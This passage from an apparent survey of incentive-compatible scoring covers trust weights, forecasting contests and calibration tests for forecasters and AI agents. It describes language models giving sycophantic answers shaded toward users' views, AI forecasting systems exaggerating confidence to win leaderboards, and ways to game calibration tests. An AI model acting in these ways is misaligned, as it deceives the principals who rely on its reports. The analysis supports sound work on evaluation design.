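The theory predicts that sycophancy varies across topics in ways that a reward for agreement alone doesn't obviously explain. With advertised precision held fixed, sycophancy should be rare where the model is nearly as good as advertised, rare where it knows almost nothing, and most common in between. A model that knows almost nothing has honest estimates so close to the user's view that it must report answers further from that view to look competent. The gap between advertised and actual precision can't predict sycophancy alone, because widening it by raising the advertised figure makes sycophancy more common, while widening it by weakening the model eventually makes it rarer.

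When advertised precision is very high and users check comparable surprises equally often, the model is also predicted to shade its answers more on topics where its remaining uncertainty is large compared with the usual spread of its honest estimates.

Existing evidence is only suggestive. Cheng and Reshidi cite a study by Çelebi and colleagues in which models adopted a user's wrong answer more often about international law than about elementary mathematics. That fits Cheng and Reshidi's account, but the difference may instead arise because models are more confident about elementary mathematics.

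A better test would use questions with known numerical answers and record what users expected beforehand. Ottaviani and Sørensen's work on forecasters suggests measuring the correlation between forecasts and their errors. If answers are shaded toward the user's expectation, the truth will on average lie farther from that expectation than the answer does, and if they are exaggerated, it will lie closer. A researcher could change how often users check surprising answers, retrain or retune the model on the users' responses, and see whether the direction of the bias changes. A preference for agreement would produce shading whether users checked surprising answers often or rarely.

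Every professional forecast is eventually checked against official statistics, whether or not it was surprising. Studies that Ottaviani and Sørensen cite found that professional forecasters exaggerate. Cheng and Reshidi's model predicts exaggeration under uniform checking, but competition between forecasters to come first would also produce it, so the finding doesn't favor either explanation.

### Choosing which reports to check

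A principal who reads an auditor's list will usually open the parts it calls faulty and leave the rest alone. Where nine parts in ten are sound, this amounts to checking surprises, and it gives the auditor a reason to call doubtful parts sound. Even a small difference in checking rates can be enough. For rules that rise steeply from a rate $a$ to certainty, Cheng and Reshidi show that sycophancy appears if

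$$(1-a)\,D_0>\tfrac12\ln\frac{\beta_H}{\beta_L}.$$

In the pump example this holds even if the manager checks 90 per cent of the unsurprising answers. With precisions of 0.6 and 0.8 instead of 0.3 and 0.97, it holds only if she checks fewer than about 6 per cent of them. (Sycophancy may also occur when the condition fails.)

The principal therefore does better to choose which reports to check before reading them, for example by drawing lots. Surprising reports often need a check anyway, because acting on them is expensive. The principal can check such a report but leave the result out of the agent's record unless the report had already been drawn. This takes discipline, since a principal who has just seen an agent proved wrong will find it hard to ignore. Alternatively, the principal can record the result of every check and give more weight to reports that were less likely to be checked.

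Random checks still leave some exaggeration if the principal judges the agent by how closely its answers resemble an able agent's. The principal can avoid this by announcing a strictly proper score and applying it to the reports it checks. If it checks every report with the same probability, the agent's expected score is that probability times what it would be under full checking, so the honest report remains the best one.

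In Bocconi University's *Why pundits can be unreliable*, Nunnari similarly advises evaluators to tie an expert's reputation to how accurate the advice proves to be rather than to the advice itself. The principal should also ask for a probability and score that, because the auditor that saw a 31 per cent chance of a fault would still call the part sound if its record counted only right and wrong verdicts.

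## Trust weights and rankings computed from past scores

A principal who scores several agents usually also uses the scores to decide whom to listen to. FiveThirtyEight, an American forecasting website, publicly rated polling firms and gave the better-rated ones more weight in its election forecasts. The Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, named its top 2 per cent "superforecasters" and paid for their travel to a conference. Forecasters in such systems have reason to care more about their weight or rank than their points. Even under a strictly proper score, where honest reports maximize expected points, they may be able to gain more weight or a higher rank by misreporting.

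### Weights that follow the record

The standard way to turn scores into influence is the multiplicative-weights update. Each forecaster starts with a weight of 1, and the principal's own forecast is based on the weighted average of the reports. After each event, the principal multiplies each forecaster's weight by

$$1+\eta S,$$

where $S$ is the forecaster's score on that event, between −1 and 0, and the learning rate $\eta$, usually below one half, sets how fast the weights change. Small differences compound. With $\eta=0.2$, a forecaster who scores −0.3 on each of 50 events ends up with nearly three times the weight of one who scores −0.4.

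*Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) studies forecasters who want to maximise their expected weight. A forecaster's current weight is already fixed when she reports, so she chooses the report with the highest expected multiplier. If $S$ is the linear score (minus the distance between report and outcome), she does best to round her belief to 0 or 1, just as she would if her reward were the score itself. Suppose one forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.49 and another is certain it will happen. Their average belief is 0.745, but they report 0 and 1. With equal weights, the principal gets an average report of 0.5, which favours neither outcome.

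The principal could multiply the weights by some other positive function of the report and the outcome. Roughgarden and Schrijvers point out that forecasters then have a strict incentive to be honest exactly when that function is a strictly proper score. This also holds for a group of forecasters who care about their total weight, because their expected total is highest when each member's expected weight is highest. The logarithmic score can't be used because its unlimited penalty would make the multiplier negative, but the Brier score works unchanged. A principal who measures accuracy by squared distance can therefore use the standard update and get honest reports.

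### When the principal cares about absolute distance

FiveThirtyEight's pollster ratings relied mainly on absolute distance. A principal that wants its own forecasts to do well on that measure needs a strictly proper score to keep the forecasters honest and a different score to judge the results.

If forecasters report honestly without any incentive, a principal who always predicts the outcome backed by more weight has a long-run loss, measured by absolute distance, of at most about twice the best forecaster's. Randomising the prediction in proportion to the weights lowers this bound to hardly more than the best forecaster's loss. Neither guarantee holds if forecasters are selfish. Under the linear update, the principal's loss can then be four times what the best forecaster would have lost by reporting her beliefs.

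An honest update doesn't fully solve the problem. With the Brier update, the worst case is that the outcome is always the opposite of what the principal predicts. For eight rounds, Ann reports 0.5 while Ben and Cara report 0 and 1. Ben and Cara take turns being wrong, so each of the three loses a total distance of 4. But Ann's Brier scores add up to −2 and theirs to −4 each, so Ann has the most weight. In the ninth round, Ann reports 1, Ben reports 0 and Cara reports 0.5. The principal follows Ann and is wrong again. Its total loss is 9 and Ben's is 4, a ratio of 2.25.

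If a forecaster's belief is 0.5, a strictly proper score must give a higher average reward for reporting 0.5 than for reporting 0 or 1, while absolute distance rates all three reports equally on average. Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that some version of this example exists for every honest weight update. No such update can guarantee a ratio of 2, and no randomised version can guarantee matching the best forecaster in the long run. Under mild conditions, the same limits apply to updates that let forecasters misreport. The best guarantees Roughgarden and Schrijvers found for honest updates were a ratio of about 3.41 without randomisation and 2.62 with it.

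These are worst cases, and results on ordinary data are much better. In a simulation with ten forecasters who drifted between being well and badly informed, three update rules that reward honest reporting lost about 2 per cent more than the best forecaster after 10,000 rounds. The linear update lost 15 to 20 per cent more when forecasters rounded their beliefs. Which of the three honest rules was used made little difference, so getting honest reports seems to matter more than picking the ideal formula.

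### When only relative weight matters

Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, object that forecasters care about their share of the total weight, since doubling everyone's weight gives nobody more influence. When forecasters want a larger share, honest reporting is no longer their best strategy, even under the Brier update.

Suppose ten forecasters have equal weights, $\eta$ is 0.5, and nine of them report a probability of 0 for an event. The tenth believes the probability is 0.5. If the event happens, the other nine lose half their weight, so the tenth's remaining weight is a larger share of the total. She therefore gains more from scoring well when the event happens than when it doesn't, and her expected share is highest if she reports about 0.62.

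Freeman and colleagues solve this with a wagering mechanism, a scheme in which people stake money on their forecasts and the accurate ones win money from the inaccurate ones. The payouts always add up to the stakes. In their version, each forecaster stakes a fraction $\eta$ of her weight in every round. (If she staked all of it, one bad forecast could cost her so much that she would take a long time to recover.) Let $\pi_i$ be forecaster $i$'s share of the weight, $S_i$ her Brier score and $\bar S$ the average score of all forecasters, weighted by their shares. Her new share is

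$$\pi_i\,\bigl(1+\eta\,(S_i-\bar S)\bigr).$$

Suppose two auditors each have a share of 0.5 and $\eta$ is 0.2. The first reports a 0.7 chance that a pump is faulty and the second reports 0.3. If the pump is faulty, they score −0.09 and −0.49, and the average is −0.29. The first auditor's share becomes $0.5\times(1+0.2\times0.2)=0.52$ and the second's becomes 0.48. If the pump is sound, the shares are reversed. If the first auditor believes the chance is 0.7, her expected share from reporting 0.7 is 0.508. Reporting 1 instead would lower it to 0.5035.

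The new shares add up to 1 automatically, so the principal never has to divide by a total that depends on the outcome. Each forecaster's share is a straight-line function of her own score, and a misreport of $r$ by a forecaster with belief $p$ costs her an expected

$$\eta\,\pi_i(1-\pi_i)(p-r)^2.$$

This is 0.0045 in the example. Under the formula, a forecaster who holds 99 per cent of the weight loses about a twenty-fifth as much from a given misreport as one who holds half, so the incentive against misreporting is weakest for the forecaster the principal relies on most.

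Honesty would be of little use if the weights settled on the wrong people. The usual test is regret, the total score of the best single forecaster, chosen with hindsight, minus the total score of the principal. For $K$ forecasters and $T$ events, Freeman and colleagues prove that regret is at most

$$2\sqrt{T\ln K}$$

if $\eta=\sqrt{\ln K/T}$. With ten forecasters, that is about 0.03 points per event over 10,000 events and 0.003 over a million. An algorithm whose regret per event shrinks towards zero like this is called "no-regret", although the total keeps growing. The proof relies on the fact that no share can exceed 1. The best forecaster starts with a share of $1/K$, which grows by a factor of about $1+\eta$ times her lead over the average in each round, so her leads can't add up to much before she holds all the weight.

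Freeman and colleagues tested the update on forecasts of American football games from a FiveThirtyEight contest, using forecasters who had predicted all 267 games in a season. It performed almost exactly as well as multiplicative weights. Both did worse than Hedge, a related algorithm that works particularly well with squared error but doesn't guarantee honesty. All the algorithms received the same recorded forecasts, so the test shows that guaranteeing honesty sacrifices little accuracy, but it doesn't measure how much forecasts improve when people have no reason to distort them.

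### Fewer reports, more winners and longer horizons

Some principals can consult only one forecaster at a time and never learn what the others would have said. For this case, Freeman and colleagues proved a weaker guarantee, with regret growing like $T^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt T$. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) showed that their algorithm's regret can actually grow that fast. Zimmert and Marinov (2024), in *Incentive-compatible Bandits*, showed that incentive compatibility does not require this faster growth. They made a small correction to how the algorithm estimates scores, which brought the growth back to $\sqrt T$, close to the best possible rate even with honest forecasters.

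*No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (Sadeghi and Fazel, 2023) extends the problem to a principal who picks several forecasters in each round. Treating every possible team as one forecaster would preserve honesty, but there are over 75 million ways to choose five people from 100. Sadeghi and Fazel instead add random noise to each forecaster's total score and pick those with the highest totals. Honesty is approximately optimal with Laplace noise, which has fairly thick tails, but not with Gaussian noise, which has thinner ones. Under Gaussian noise, a forecaster far behind the leaders needs a very large random boost to be selected, and each extra point raises her chance by more than the last, so she can improve her chance by gambling on a dishonest report.

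All the guarantees of honesty so far assume that a forecaster cares only about the next round. A share two rounds ahead is no longer a straight-line function of today's score, because today's shares also affect how the principal calculates the next update. Freeman and colleagues found the resulting gain from misreporting negligible in their examples. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) proves something similar for a common version of multiplicative weights. Whatever combination of future rounds a forecaster wants to be selected in, a report that differs from her belief by more than $4\eta$ is always worse than some other report. With $\eta=0.01$, she has no reason to shade a probability by more than 0.04.

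### A prize for the highest score

Many contests reward only the people at the top. Suppose three auditors assess the same part, which is faulty with probability 0.5:

| Auditor | Report | Brier score if faulty | Brier score if sound | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Ben | 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.41 |
| Cara | 0.1 | −0.81 | −0.01 | −0.41 |

Frongillo and colleagues use forecasts from Ann, Ben and Cara to show why the usual contest rule fails even though the Brier score is strictly proper. Ann has the best expected score but can't win, because Ben wins if the part is faulty and Cara wins if it is sound. If Ann reports 1 instead, her expected score falls to −0.50 but her chance of winning rises from zero to one half.

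Extreme reports can help against a single rival too. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters, one who believes an event has a probability of 0.8 and one who believes it is 0.9. If both are honest, the first wins only when the event doesn't happen, so she thinks her chance of winning is 0.2. If she instead reports slightly more than 0.9, she wins whenever the event happens, which raises her estimated chance to 0.8. The rule is also bad at identifying the better forecaster. If both are honest and the true probability is 0.8, the less accurate one wins four times out of five.

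Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest without randomness can make honesty the only best policy, whatever score it uses. For each set of outcomes, such a contest can only pick one of the entrants as the winner, but an entrant can report infinitely many probabilities. Some different reports must therefore lead to the same winner for every set of outcomes.

### Awarding the prize by lottery

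Witkowski and colleagues propose a lottery in which accuracy buys a better chance of winning. For a single event with $n$ forecasters, it works as follows:

1. Add 1 to each Brier score, so that every score lies between 0 and 1.
2. Give each forecaster a starting chance of $1/n$.
3. Add $1/n$ times the difference between her score and the average score of the others.
4. Draw the winner using these chances, which always add up to 1.

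If the part is faulty, Ann's score is 0.75 and the others average 0.59, so her chance of winning is $\tfrac13+\tfrac13\times0.16$, or about 0.39. Ben's is 0.51 and Cara's is 0.11. If the part is sound, Ben and Cara swap chances. Ann therefore wins 39 per cent of the time on average and the others 31 per cent each. Reporting 1 would lower her chance to 30 per cent.

Ann can't affect the other forecasters' scores, so her chance of winning is a constant plus $1/n$ times her own score. She therefore maximises that chance by maximising her expected Brier score, which she does by reporting honestly. This holds even if she thinks her rivals know more than she does. It also holds if she dislikes risk, because there is only one prize and a higher chance of winning it is always better. Dividing each score by the total would also produce valid chances, but the total depends on the outcome, so forecasters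 would again have a reason to misreport their beliefs.

The drawback is that the best forecaster often loses. No forecaster's chance of winning can exceed $2/n$, so in a field of 100 even a perfect forecaster facing 99 very poor ones wins at most 2 per cent of the time. Averaging the chances over many events doesn't raise this limit. For one event and two forecasters, Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no incentive-compatible contest can do better without sometimes favouring the less accurate forecaster.

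With many events, the principal can run a separate lottery for each one, award the winner a point, and give the prize to whoever has the most points. A better chance of winning a point on any event raises a forecaster's chance of winning the prize, so forecasters still do best by reporting honestly, as long as they think the events are unrelated. As the number of events grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win.

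That can take a very long time. In the field of 100, the perfect forecaster expects two points from 100 events, and each hopeless rival expects about one. With 99 rivals, at least one will probably have four or more points. Frongillo and colleagues prove that the number of events needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of forecasters. They also suggest a less exact alternative, which is to choose the winner at random with probability proportional to $e^{\eta\times\text{total score}}$. This is the version of multiplicative weights that keeps reports within $4\eta$ of beliefs.

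The table shows how many events their formulas require for a 90 per cent chance of picking someone whose average squared error against the true probabilities is within 0.1 of the best.

| Entrants | A lottery for each event | Multiplicative weights | Highest score, if everyone were honest anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 410,000 | 152,000 | 1,400 |
| 1,000 | 5.3 million | 198,000 | 1,800 |

These numbers are sufficient, but smaller ones might be too. The comparison down each column is more reliable than the figures themselves. When the number of entrants increases tenfold, the lottery's requirement increases thirteenfold and the others barely change. A principal with many entrants therefore has good reason to accept approximate honesty.

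*No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) uses the lottery to build the first no-regret algorithm under which honest reporting is exactly optimal for forecasters who care about any future round. Before each round, the algorithm runs a new lottery for every past event, picking one forecaster at random and giving her a penalty point with a probability that rises with her error. It then follows the forecaster with the fewest penalty points. Because each event tests only one forecaster, the algorithm learns slowly. Its regret bound grows with the square root of the number of forecasters, while the bound for ordinary algorithms grows only with the square root of that number's logarithm. For 100 forecasters, this makes the bound about five times as large, not counting a further factor that Komiyama and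 colleagues think a better proof would remove.

### Gambling for rank in real contests

Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, runs an annual contest to forecast the American college basketball tournament. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, said afterwards that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize. According to an interview excerpt reprinted in *wisdom of week 20* (2017), he simulated the contest 10,000 times and estimated that his strategy raised his chance of finishing in the top five from 15 to 25 per cent. The 25 per cent figure was for two entries, so some of the gain may have come from the second. Battelle's *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket* reports that he beat more than 440 competitors and that he and a colleague at Battelle, a research organisation, were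 trying to improve the optimisation for the following year.

Others had thought this way before him. Arfa (2015), whose team came 79th out of 341, advised entrants to "gamble more" by changing a few forecasts by hand, and said that most of the top and bottom teams had done this. Gambling should produce this pattern because it spreads entrants towards both ends of the table. These accounts establish that some successful entrants distorted their forecasts on purpose, but not how common this was or how much accuracy the organisers lost.

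Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found that the scoring rule on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, wasn't proper. On Metaculus, another such site, tournaments with prizes for the top few places encouraged forecasters to distort their probabilities and discouraged them from sharing information. Sharing a useful fact improves everyone's forecasts, which helps the principal but hurts the rank of the person who found it.

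Kaggle's basketball contest is now much larger. LaRock (2026), in *Fail Better, Then Finish 21st*, describes coming 21st out of 3,485 entries. A bigger field makes an honest forecast less likely to finish first, because more rivals take risks and a few of them get lucky.

Leaderboards for AI forecasting systems create the same incentive if they rank systems by average score and attention goes mainly to the leader. Training a system on a strictly proper score doesn't remove this incentive, because the developer still chooses which version to enter, and a version that exaggerates its confidence may have a worse expected score but a better chance of coming first. Developers who enter several versions can have a different one lean towards each outcome on the hardest questions.

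Witkowski and colleagues suggest ranking entrants by the number of event lotteries they win, which keeps honesty optimal as long as everyone prefers a higher place. This would not suit a contest like Kaggle's, because with one lottery per game and thousands of entrants, nearly everyone would win none and tie. The 2017 contest covered a knockout tournament with 68 teams, which has only 67 games. The 2,278 events that Frongillo and colleagues count are the possible pairings among those teams.

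## Calibration tests and the choice of which forecasts count

A principal with only one agent can't rank it against others, but it can check the agent's calibration. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, about 70 per cent of the claims to which it gives a probability of 0.7 turn out to be true. Calibration gives a stated probability a plain meaning, but it is a poor trust metric on its own. Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters in a place where it rains every second day. One alternates between 100 and 0 per cent and is always right, while the other says 50 per cent every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first helps people decide whether to carry an umbrella.

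### Three parts of the Brier score

Suppose the auditing agent inspects many plants, each with the same six suspects, and its beliefs are correct. In the long run, 57.5 per cent of the suspects are faulty. (The base rate of 0.1 covers everything an auditor might suspect, and these six stand out.) Group the claims by the probability $r$ that the agent stated. If $n_r$ of the $N$ claims received the report $r$, a share $f_r$ of those were true, and $\bar f$ is the share of all claims that were true, the average Brier score is

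$$-\frac1N\sum_r n_r(r-f_r)^2+\frac1N\sum_r n_r(f_r-\bar f)^2-\bar f(1-\bar f).$$

The first sum is the calibration error. The second is the resolution, which measures how well the reports separate claims that are often true from claims that are seldom true. The last term, the uncertainty, depends only on the outcomes. It is 0.244 for every agent in this table:

| Agent | Reports | Calibration error | Resolution | Average Brier score |
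|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest auditor | 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0 | 0.095 | −0.150 |
| Exaggerator | 1, 1, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0 | 0.017 | 0.095 | −0.167 |
| Agent that states the average | 0.575 six times | 0 | 0 | −0.244 |

A principal who looked only at calibration would prefer the third agent to the second, although the third can't tell one suspect from another.

The principal can also correct the exaggerator's numbers. After enough plants, it knows that claims reported at 0.9 are true 70 per cent of the time, and it can read every 0.9 as 0.7. Once all the reports are corrected this way, the exaggerator scores almost the same as the honest auditor. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, show that every proper score splits into a calibration part and a part that measures how informative the grouping is. Their simplest procedure replaces each report with the share of claims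 in its group that have been true so far. This kind of correction doesn't help with the third agent, because its reports don't distinguish between the claims.

### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

The third agent had to know the average. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who chooses her forecasts partly at random can pass a calibration test without that knowledge, whatever the weather.

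Suppose a forecaster plays a game against a rainmaker who controls the weather and wants her to fail the calibration test. Each day they choose at the same time, and both remember the past. If she follows a fixed formula, he can work out her forecast, make it rain whenever the forecast is below one half and keep it dry otherwise. Every number she uses will then be at least 0.5 away from the frequency of rain on the days she uses it, so she has to randomise to pass.

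Now suppose the rainmaker has to reveal his strategy first, including the odds of any dice he rolls. The forecaster then knows each day's chance of rain and can announce it, rounded to one of $N$ evenly spaced values. *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) shows that rounding adds at most $1/(2N)$ to her average calibration error, and luck adds at most $\tfrac12\sqrt{N/T}$ over $T$ days. With ten values and 1,000 days, each bound is 0.05, for a total of 0.1.

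The last step uses von Neumann's minimax theorem. In a finite game like this one, if the forecaster can keep her expected error below 0.1 when she knows the rainmaker's strategy, she also has a single randomised strategy that keeps it below 0.1 whatever strategy he uses. This argument proves that the strategy exists but doesn't construct it, though other proofs do. According to Hart, several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper because the result "cannot be true", and it took seven years to appear.

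The forecaster needs to see each outcome before making the next forecast, so an auditor who must hand in every report before anyone opens a part can't use this trick.

A stricter test could check calibration separately on particular sets of days, such as even days or days after rain. This catches some bad forecasters. If the weather always alternates between two wet days and two dry days, a constant forecast of 50 per cent passes on even days and on odd days but fails on days that follow two dry ones. However, Foster and Vohra (2011) explain in their survey *Calibration* that a randomising forecaster can pass any countable list of such checks, including every check that a computer program could carry out.

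Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended the result beyond calibration. If a test ends after a fixed number of periods and has at least a 95 per cent chance of passing a forecaster who states the true probabilities, an ignorant forecaster can also pass it with at least that chance, on every possible sequence of outcomes. The proof again uses a game against Nature. If the forecaster knew Nature's probabilities, she could report them and pass with the required chance. The minimax theorem then gives her a strategy that achieves this without knowing them. Keeping the test secret doesn't help, since she can treat a secret test as a random draw from known ones. Shmaya later proved that an ignorant forecaster can pass even tests with no time limit, if those tests use only the forecasts made and the outcomes.

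### What the principal can still find out

These theorems concern a principal who tests one forecaster and assumes nothing about the world. A principal who can rule out some kinds of world in advance may be able to design a test that an ignorant forecaster fails. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, constructed a test that an ignorant forecaster can't reliably pass, but it requires her whole forecasting method, including what she would have forecast if events had gone differently. A test can also exploit limits on the forecaster's computing power. Foster and Vohra's survey describes a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, which nobody knows how to do efficiently.

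The most robust tests compare rival forecasters, because under any proper rule an ignorant rival can't expect to beat an honest forecaster with correct probabilities. The comparison is especially simple with the logarithmic score, where the difference between two forecasters' total scores is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they gave to everything that happened. *On comparison of expert* (2017) shows that a few natural requirements lead to essentially one test, based on this ratio. The honest auditor outscores the agent that always says 0.575 by an average of 1.33 logarithmic points per plant, so after five plants it will typically have given the actual outcomes about 760 times as much probability.

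Cross-calibration, proposed by Feinberg and Stewart, groups the days by the combination of forecasts given and checks each forecaster's accuracy within each group. If Ann says 0.7 and Ben says 0.5 on the same days, it can't rain on both 70 and 50 per cent of them, so at least one forecaster must be wrong. According to *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019), a forecaster who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass, while an ignorant one tested alongside her has no chance of passing except in a set of possible worlds that is small in a technical sense.

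Both methods work only if someone is well informed. If none of the forecasters is, they can all produce false forecasts that pass a comparative test. The comparison also fails if a forecaster knows both her rival's method and the comparison rule, because she then faces a test she knows in advance again.

### How binned calibration error rewards vagueness

Expected calibration error, the usual measure for language models, sorts a model's stated confidences into bins. It then averages the distance between each bin's average confidence and its share of correct answers, giving fuller bins more weight. RLCR's low error of 0.03 on HotpotQA doesn't by itself show that the model does more than state its average accuracy, 62 per cent, every time.

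Vague reports can score better than honest ones on a calibration test. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) considers claims whose true probabilities are spread between one third and two thirds. If each distinct report forms its own group, an honest agent has one claim per group. The observed frequency in each group is then 0 or 1, so the agent's calibration error is at least one third however many claims it makes. An agent that always reports 0.5 has an error close to zero.

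Binning reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) show in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* that with $n$ claims and $m$ bins, an honest agent's error from luck alone is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{m/n}$, while the error from luck for an agent that puts all its reports in one bin is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. For 1,000 claims with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, the expected error is about 0.03 for an honest agent whose reports are sorted into ten bins, and about 0.01 for an agent that always reports 0.5.

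The number of bins can change which model looks better. Lu and colleagues measured calibration error for versions of an image classifier, using 5 bins and then 2,000. Under the usual measure, the relationship between calibration error and the quality of the predictions reversed when the number of bins changed. Under measures designed to remove the incentive to misreport, it stayed much the same.

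### Truthful calibration measures

Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, began a systematic search for a better measure. They wanted it to have three properties:

- Truthfulness: an agent that knows the true probabilities gets the lowest expected error by reporting them.
- Completeness: as claims accumulate, the average error of a calibrated agent goes to zero.
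- Soundness: the average error of a miscalibrated agent does not.

The Brier score is truthful and sound but not complete, since an agent that honestly reports 0.5 for fair coins incurs a loss of 0.25 on every toss. The established calibration measures are complete and sound but not truthful.

Hartline and colleagues found a measure with all three properties for the case where the agent makes all its reports before seeing any outcome and the outcomes are independent. They call it the averaged two-bin calibration error. Draw a cut-off $q$ at random between 0 and 1 and divide the $T$ reports into those below $q$ and the rest. With $y_t$ equal to 1 if claim $t$ is true and 0 if it is false, calculate

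$$\frac1{T^2}\left[\Big(\sum_{r_t<q}(r_t-y_t)\Big)^2+\Big(\sum_{r_t\ge q}(r_t-y_t)\Big)^2\right]$$

and average the result over all cut-offs.

To see why honesty is best, take a single bin. If the true chances are $p_t$, the expected square of its sum is

$$\Big(\sum (r_t-p_t)\Big)^2+\sum p_t(1-p_t),$$

because the variances of independent outcomes add up. An honest agent makes the first part zero. The second part, added over both bins, is the same total however the claims are divided, so the agent can't reduce it by moving claims between bins. The ordinary squared version of binned error divides each bin's term by the bin's size, which gives the agent a reason to crowd its claims together.

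If the principal draws 600 claims at random from a pool in which the auditor's six beliefs are equally common, the honest auditor's expected error is 0.00025. The expected error is 0.00041 for the uninformative agent that always says 0.575, and about 0.005 for the exaggerator from the first table. The honest auditor now does best, but the uninformative agent still beats the exaggerator, as it should on a measure of calibration, so a principal who wants a single number for trust still needs a proper score.

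When a truthful measure is applied to stated confidence, it can still reward a deliberately worse answer, as the plain Brier score does. Lu and colleagues prevent this by adding $1/n$ times the share of wrong answers, where $n$ is the number of claims. This term becomes negligible as $n$ grows.

When outcomes arrive one at a time, an agent can use later reports to offset earlier misses. Haghtalab and colleagues describe a repeating series of a coin toss, a certain 0 and a certain 1. An honest forecaster says 0.5, 0 and 1, and the share of her coin tosses that come up 1 will usually differ a little from 0.5. A strategic forecaster also says 0.5 for the coin, then waits for the result. If it comes up 1, she says 0.5 again for the certain 0, and if it comes up 0, she says 0.5 for the certain 1. Exactly half of the outcomes she forecasts at 0.5 are then 1s. Haghtalab and colleagues propose a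 measure that averages the error over random selections of the days, so she no longer knows which misses to cancel. Honest forecasting then gives an error within a constant factor of the lowest possible.

Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, proved that no complete and sound calibration measure can be exactly truthful in this setting. After an unlikely run of outcomes, an honest forecaster's record can look so badly calibrated that a false report would improve it. But such runs are rare, and the gain from misreporting can be tiny. Gokul and colleagues subtract an allowance for luck from an existing measure and add a small Brier term. The ratio of the honest forecaster's expected error to the lowest possible expected error then approaches 1 almost exponentially fast as the number of forecasts grows. This should be close enough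 to exact truthfulness for most principals.

### Judging forecasters by the disasters

A principal can undermine even a strictly proper score by choosing which forecasts to count after seeing the outcomes. Suppose a forecaster assesses 1,000 pumps. She correctly gives 100 of them a 0.6 chance of failing and the other 900 a 0.05 chance, so about 105 fail. An alarmist gives every pump a 0.9 chance. Over all the pumps, the forecaster's average Brier score is −0.07 and the alarmist's is −0.73. If the principal reviews only the pumps that failed, the forecaster scores −0.48 and the alarmist −0.01.

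Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) describe in *Forecaster's Dilemma* how often the public judges forecasters this way after financial crashes, storms and earthquakes. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for not warning people of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309. The scientists were acquitted on appeal.

Lerch and colleagues also simulated a quantity that forecasters could only partly predict. One forecaster used all the available information, and an "extremist" added a large constant to the same forecast. Over all cases, the first forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. On the highest 5 per cent of outcomes, the errors were 2.12 and 1.61, so the extremist appeared to be better. When the quantity was easy to predict, the first forecaster had the lower error even on extreme outcomes.

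Giving disasters extra weight causes a milder version of the same problem. If the principal multiplies the Brier score by $w_1$ when the event happens and $w_0$ when it doesn't, an agent with belief $p$ does best to report

$$\frac{w_1p}{w_1p+w_0(1-p)}.$$

If failures count five times as much as successes, an agent that believes the probability of failure is 0.1 should report 0.36. If only failures count, it should always report 1.

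The remedy is to choose what to emphasize before the outcome is known. For yes-or-no claims, Kramer and Rosenthal's utility weights already meet this condition, because they depend on the part and not on whether it fails. For a quantity such as rainfall, a forecast implies a probability that the quantity will exceed each possible level, and the principal can add up the Brier scores for all levels, with more weight on the high ones. Every day then counts toward the score, including dry days for which somebody predicted a flood. In the simulation, this weighting put the extremist back in last place. However, Lerch and colleagues found that the ordinary logarithmic score was often at least as good at distinguishing better forecasts from worse ones, so special weights may not be worth the trouble.

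### When agents answer different questions

Agents can also choose which forecasts count. Sempere and Lawsen prove that if a forecaster's average squared error is $p(1-p)$, with $p$ below one half, she should skip every question whose probability lies between $p$ and $1-p$, even if she knows that probability exactly. The honest auditor's average error of 0.150 corresponds to $p=0.18$, so it should drop the faults at 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Its average error is then 0.076, so it should also drop those at 0.9 and 0.1. It then reports only the first fault, as an agent rewarded for precision does.

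The cleanest solution is to make everyone answer the same questions. If some don't, the principal can fill in the missing scores by a rule. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) describes a competition in which the organisers gave latecomers the median score for each day before their first forecast, so they gained no advantage over the typical forecaster by waiting for an easy moment.

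Even when all forecasters answer the same questions, the mix of questions can affect who scores best. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions that are coin tosses and 50 about events with a 5 per cent chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses has an average squared error of 0.125. One who knows only the base rate of the rare events but cuts the error on the coin tosses from 0.25 to 0.15 gets about 0.10. The second forecaster scores better, though the first may be far more useful to a principal worried about rare disasters.

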